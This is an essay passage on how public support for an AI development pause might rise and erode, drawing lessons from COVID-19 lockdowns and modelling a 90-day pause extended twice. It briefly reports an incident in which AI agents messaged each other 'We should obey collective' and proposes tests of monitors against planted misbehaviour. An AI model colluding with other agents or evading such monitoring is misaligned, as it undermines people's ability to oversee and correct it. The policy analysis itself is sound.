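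The same problem exists between countries. Trump rejected a slowdown in September because the United States leads China and "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted by Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Amodei also considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That argument supports a 90-day wait better than a pause with no end date, since a lead of a few months allows only a few months of delay.

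Opponents also fear that AI development would never restart. wolajacy argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) that recent progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to revive, so a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, thinks this is unlikely because people would not forget about something so valuable (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). The pandemic cannot settle this, because shops could reopen after a lockdown with their customers and premises still there, whereas AI companies would have to persuade investors to commit enormous sums again.

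Other critics think Amodei is offering far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants to stop the car. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

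### What AI writers took from the pandemic

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) was an early attempt to draw lessons for AI from COVID-19. "Slow takeoff" means that advanced AI arrives gradually, which should let people learn from experience, notice warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued that governments had all three advantages before the pandemic and wasted them. They had not generalised the lessons of SARS, a related virus that spread in 2003. Many wasted February 2020, when they could have bought protective equipment and expanded testing. As late as March, some articles still described the disease as no worse than flu.

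One reader objected that the world had seen many pandemics but never advanced AI. Krakovna agreed that the comparison was uncertain. She suggested that the scramble of 2020 was more like an AI takeoff lasting months, while the poor preparation in earlier years was more like a slow takeoff.

Krakovna's argument is mostly about whether institutions and experts recognise a danger in time. It implies that the public may hear about the danger late and from people who disagree with each other, but it barely addresses what the public will tolerate afterwards. The COVID-19 record is more encouraging on that question, at least at first, since most people followed restrictions that Australia's planners had expected them to reject.

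A later post, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, objects that such comparisons were written in the middle of the crisis, and aims to draw on the whole pandemic instead. This is sensible, because someone writing in May 2020 would have seen hesitant governments and willing citizens, but not the long decline in support or the full extent of the American party divide.

Opponents of AI regulation use COVID-19 as an example of overreaction. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI because it is a tool with many separate uses. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). In *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), a Patriot Post opinion piece, the conservative activist Gary Bauer accuses Democrats of spreading fear before an election, as he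 believes they did in 2020. The piece repeats baseless claims about election fraud and is not a reliable account of the pandemic, but it shows how easily opponents can use the comparison to argue against a pause.

Advocates of an AI pause should be careful about comparing it to lockdowns. "We locked down for a virus, so we can pause AI" may persuade someone who is proud of having stayed at home. But most Republicans now think there should have been fewer restrictions where they lived, and to them the comparison is an argument against a pause.

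### Five predictions

No country has paused AI, so the pandemic findings can only suggest what would happen if one did.

Support should be highest soon after a harm that people can see. French opposition to phone tracking fell sharply within a month as deaths rose. The OpenAI incident had a similar effect on people in the industry. OpenAI paused its training, the employees published their letter, and Amodei, who had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, gave the incident as one of two reasons for changing his mind. The public seems to have reacted less, since almost the same share of Americans said AI was moving too fast in polls before and after the incident. Nobody had been hurt and little money had been lost. Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, tried to make the incident more vivid by quoting the agents' messages to one another, such as "We should obey collective."

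Even a serious harm might not increase support for a pause if people blamed the government for it, or doubted that the government could protect them, as many people in France did in spring 2020.

Support should then erode as the threat seems to recede. This could happen quickly with AI, because a pause would stop the release of more powerful models, which are a large part of what alarms people. If the pause prevented a disaster, people would see no disaster and might conclude that the pause had been unnecessary, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Support would hold up if the models already in use kept causing trouble, and it could also hold up if people got used to the pause. During the pandemic, mask-wearing rose while distancing declined, and a pause would take even less daily effort than wearing a mask.

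Unexpected extensions would probably reduce support for a pause more than those announced in advance, judging by how Italians reacted to the prospect of a longer lockdown. Anthropic has handled its own delay fairly well by saying from the start that the January date could slip, although "satisfied with its safety progress" is a vague standard. Surprise would probably matter less if few people believed the first date, or if a new incident gave an obvious reason to continue the pause.

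Exemptions for the powerful would probably damage trust. There is clearer evidence that the Cummings affair reduced trust than that it reduced compliance, and this matters for a pause because it depends on voters' support. The most likely exemptions are for the armed forces and for companies' internal use of their best models. If a law stopped only public releases, companies could keep using systems that nobody else was allowed to have. People may accept an exemption for an activity, such as medical research, if it applies to everyone doing that activity. The Dutch participants who advised on lifting restrictions objected less to favouring certain industries than to favouring certain people.

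Party leaders can split a consensus, and they probably helped split American support for COVID-19 restrictions. Most people in both parties now think AI is moving too fast, but a split may already be starting, because Trump opposes a slowdown and the most prominent politician calling for a pause is on the left. The split might stay small if Republican leaders proposed a slowdown of their own. This is conceivable, since Sacks has told companies to slow down and the White House persuaded them to sign a voluntary safety accord in September. A split is also less likely when people are thinking about results rather than politicians, as in the American choice experiment.

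### How a pause differs from a lockdown

A lockdown needed millions of people to change their behaviour every day. An AI pause would bind a few companies, and voters would only have to tolerate it. This removes most of the problem of fatigue, because people would not have to go months without visiting friends. Inspectors could also watch a few companies far more closely than the police could watch every household.

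But public tolerance gives a policy little political protection. Opponents of a pause would be few, rich and highly motivated, while most of its supporters rank AI well below other issues. Sanders speaks of technology companies putting hundreds of millions of dollars into campaign contributions and lobbying. A government could probably sustain a pause for longer than a lockdown without the public rebelling, but it might also face little objection if it ended the pause.

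As with distancing, support for a pause would depend partly on what others did, in this case rival companies and China. Proof that Chinese developers had also stopped would probably strengthen American support more than another warning about the danger, and a credible report that they were secretly continuing could end that support.

A pause would mostly deprive people of future benefits, which is easier to bear than having a business closed. People rarely miss a product they have never used. This advantage should shrink with time, because opponents can point to particular people whom the missing benefits might have helped. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A similar story about a drug delayed by the pause would be hard to answer, even if nobody could show that AI would have found the drug. Some losses would be immediate, such as construction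 workers' wages and savings invested in technology shares. A government could compensate the workers fairly cheaply, as many did in the pandemic, but it could hardly compensate everyone whose pension fund fell.

People cannot avoid a dangerous AI system by staying at home, as they could the virus. Frightened people would therefore need a rule to protect them, which should turn more of their fear into support for a pause. But if a government hesitates over AI, public caution will not slow anything down, whereas in March 2020 people in Britain cut their contacts while their government was still deciding what to do. People who feel that they can do nothing may also prefer not to think about the subject.

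Finally, AI risk has no daily count of deaths, which on balance probably hurts support the most. During the pandemic, rising hospital numbers partly revived people's concern with each wave. With AI, people would have to rely on experts who disagree, some of whom work for the companies involved. The lack of a count would help in one way, because the public could not see deaths fall to zero and conclude that the danger had passed.

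Amodei wants the law to require independent evaluators inside AI companies, and their regular reports could partly replace the count. The reports would need careful explanation, because better monitoring finds more incidents and the numbers could rise even as AI got safer.

### A 90-day pause, extended twice

Suppose an AI system disables card payments across the United States for two days. On 1 March the government orders companies to stop training more capable models for 90 days. It extends the pause by another 90 days on 30 May and again on 28 August, so the pause ends on 26 November.

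In one version, the government publishes three conditions on the first day:

1. Independent evaluators are working inside every company that trains the most powerful models.
2. The developer has explained what caused the failure, and other companies have checked their own models for it.
3. In a test with 100 planted cases of misbehaviour, the companies' monitoring systems catch at least 95.

The government says that 30 May is a review date, that it expects at least one extension, and that anything beyond 270 days would need a vote in Congress. By the first review, the companies have met the first two conditions, but their monitors catch only 70 cases. The monitors catch 88 by the second review and 96 in November. People who dislike the pause can still see why it continues and how close it is to ending. According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI's leaders have proposed a similar arrangement in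 which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability.

In the other version, the government says only that the pause will last 90 days while experts make AI safe. On 30 May it announces that the experts need more time, and in August it says so again. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the experts have made any progress. Companies say the pause will never end, and people who believed the first date have a reason to listen to the companies.

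Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the two versions might diverge. Suppose support starts at 65 percent and falls by 4 points every 90 days as the memory of the outage fades. Each extension lowers it by another 3 points if people expected the extension and by 6 if they did not. The drop is twice as large for unexpected extensions because, in the Italian study, the odds of planning to comply less roughly doubled when an extension was much longer than expected.

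| | Published conditions | No published conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 65% | 65% |
| 30 May, after the first extension | 58% | 55% |
| 28 August, after the second extension | 51% | 45% |
| 26 November | 47% | 41% |

The conditions preserve 6 points of support, enough to keep a majority through the second extension. But fading memory lowers support by 12 points in both versions, so on these assumptions clear conditions slow the decline without stopping it. The real gap could be smaller, because the Italians were considering another few weeks or months at home, while most Americans would hardly notice an AI pause in their daily lives. It could also be larger if the test results slowed the fading by reminding people of the danger.

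Conditions can also backfire. If the government demanded proof that AI was safe, the pause would effectively be indefinite. If it extended the pause after companies had met all three conditions, it would break an explicit promise and probably lose more trust than if it had promised nothing. Companies might also train their monitors to pass the test without making them much better at catching real misbehaviour.

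These conditions also would not answer the objection about China. Bauer estimates that China is six to nine months behind the United States, so a 270-day pause could use up the whole lead unless China also stopped or export controls slowed it down. The government could add a fourth condition that would end the pause early if a foreign developer was about to overtake American ones. That might reassure many voters, but it would give every company that wanted to restart a reason to exaggerate what its foreign rivals could do.
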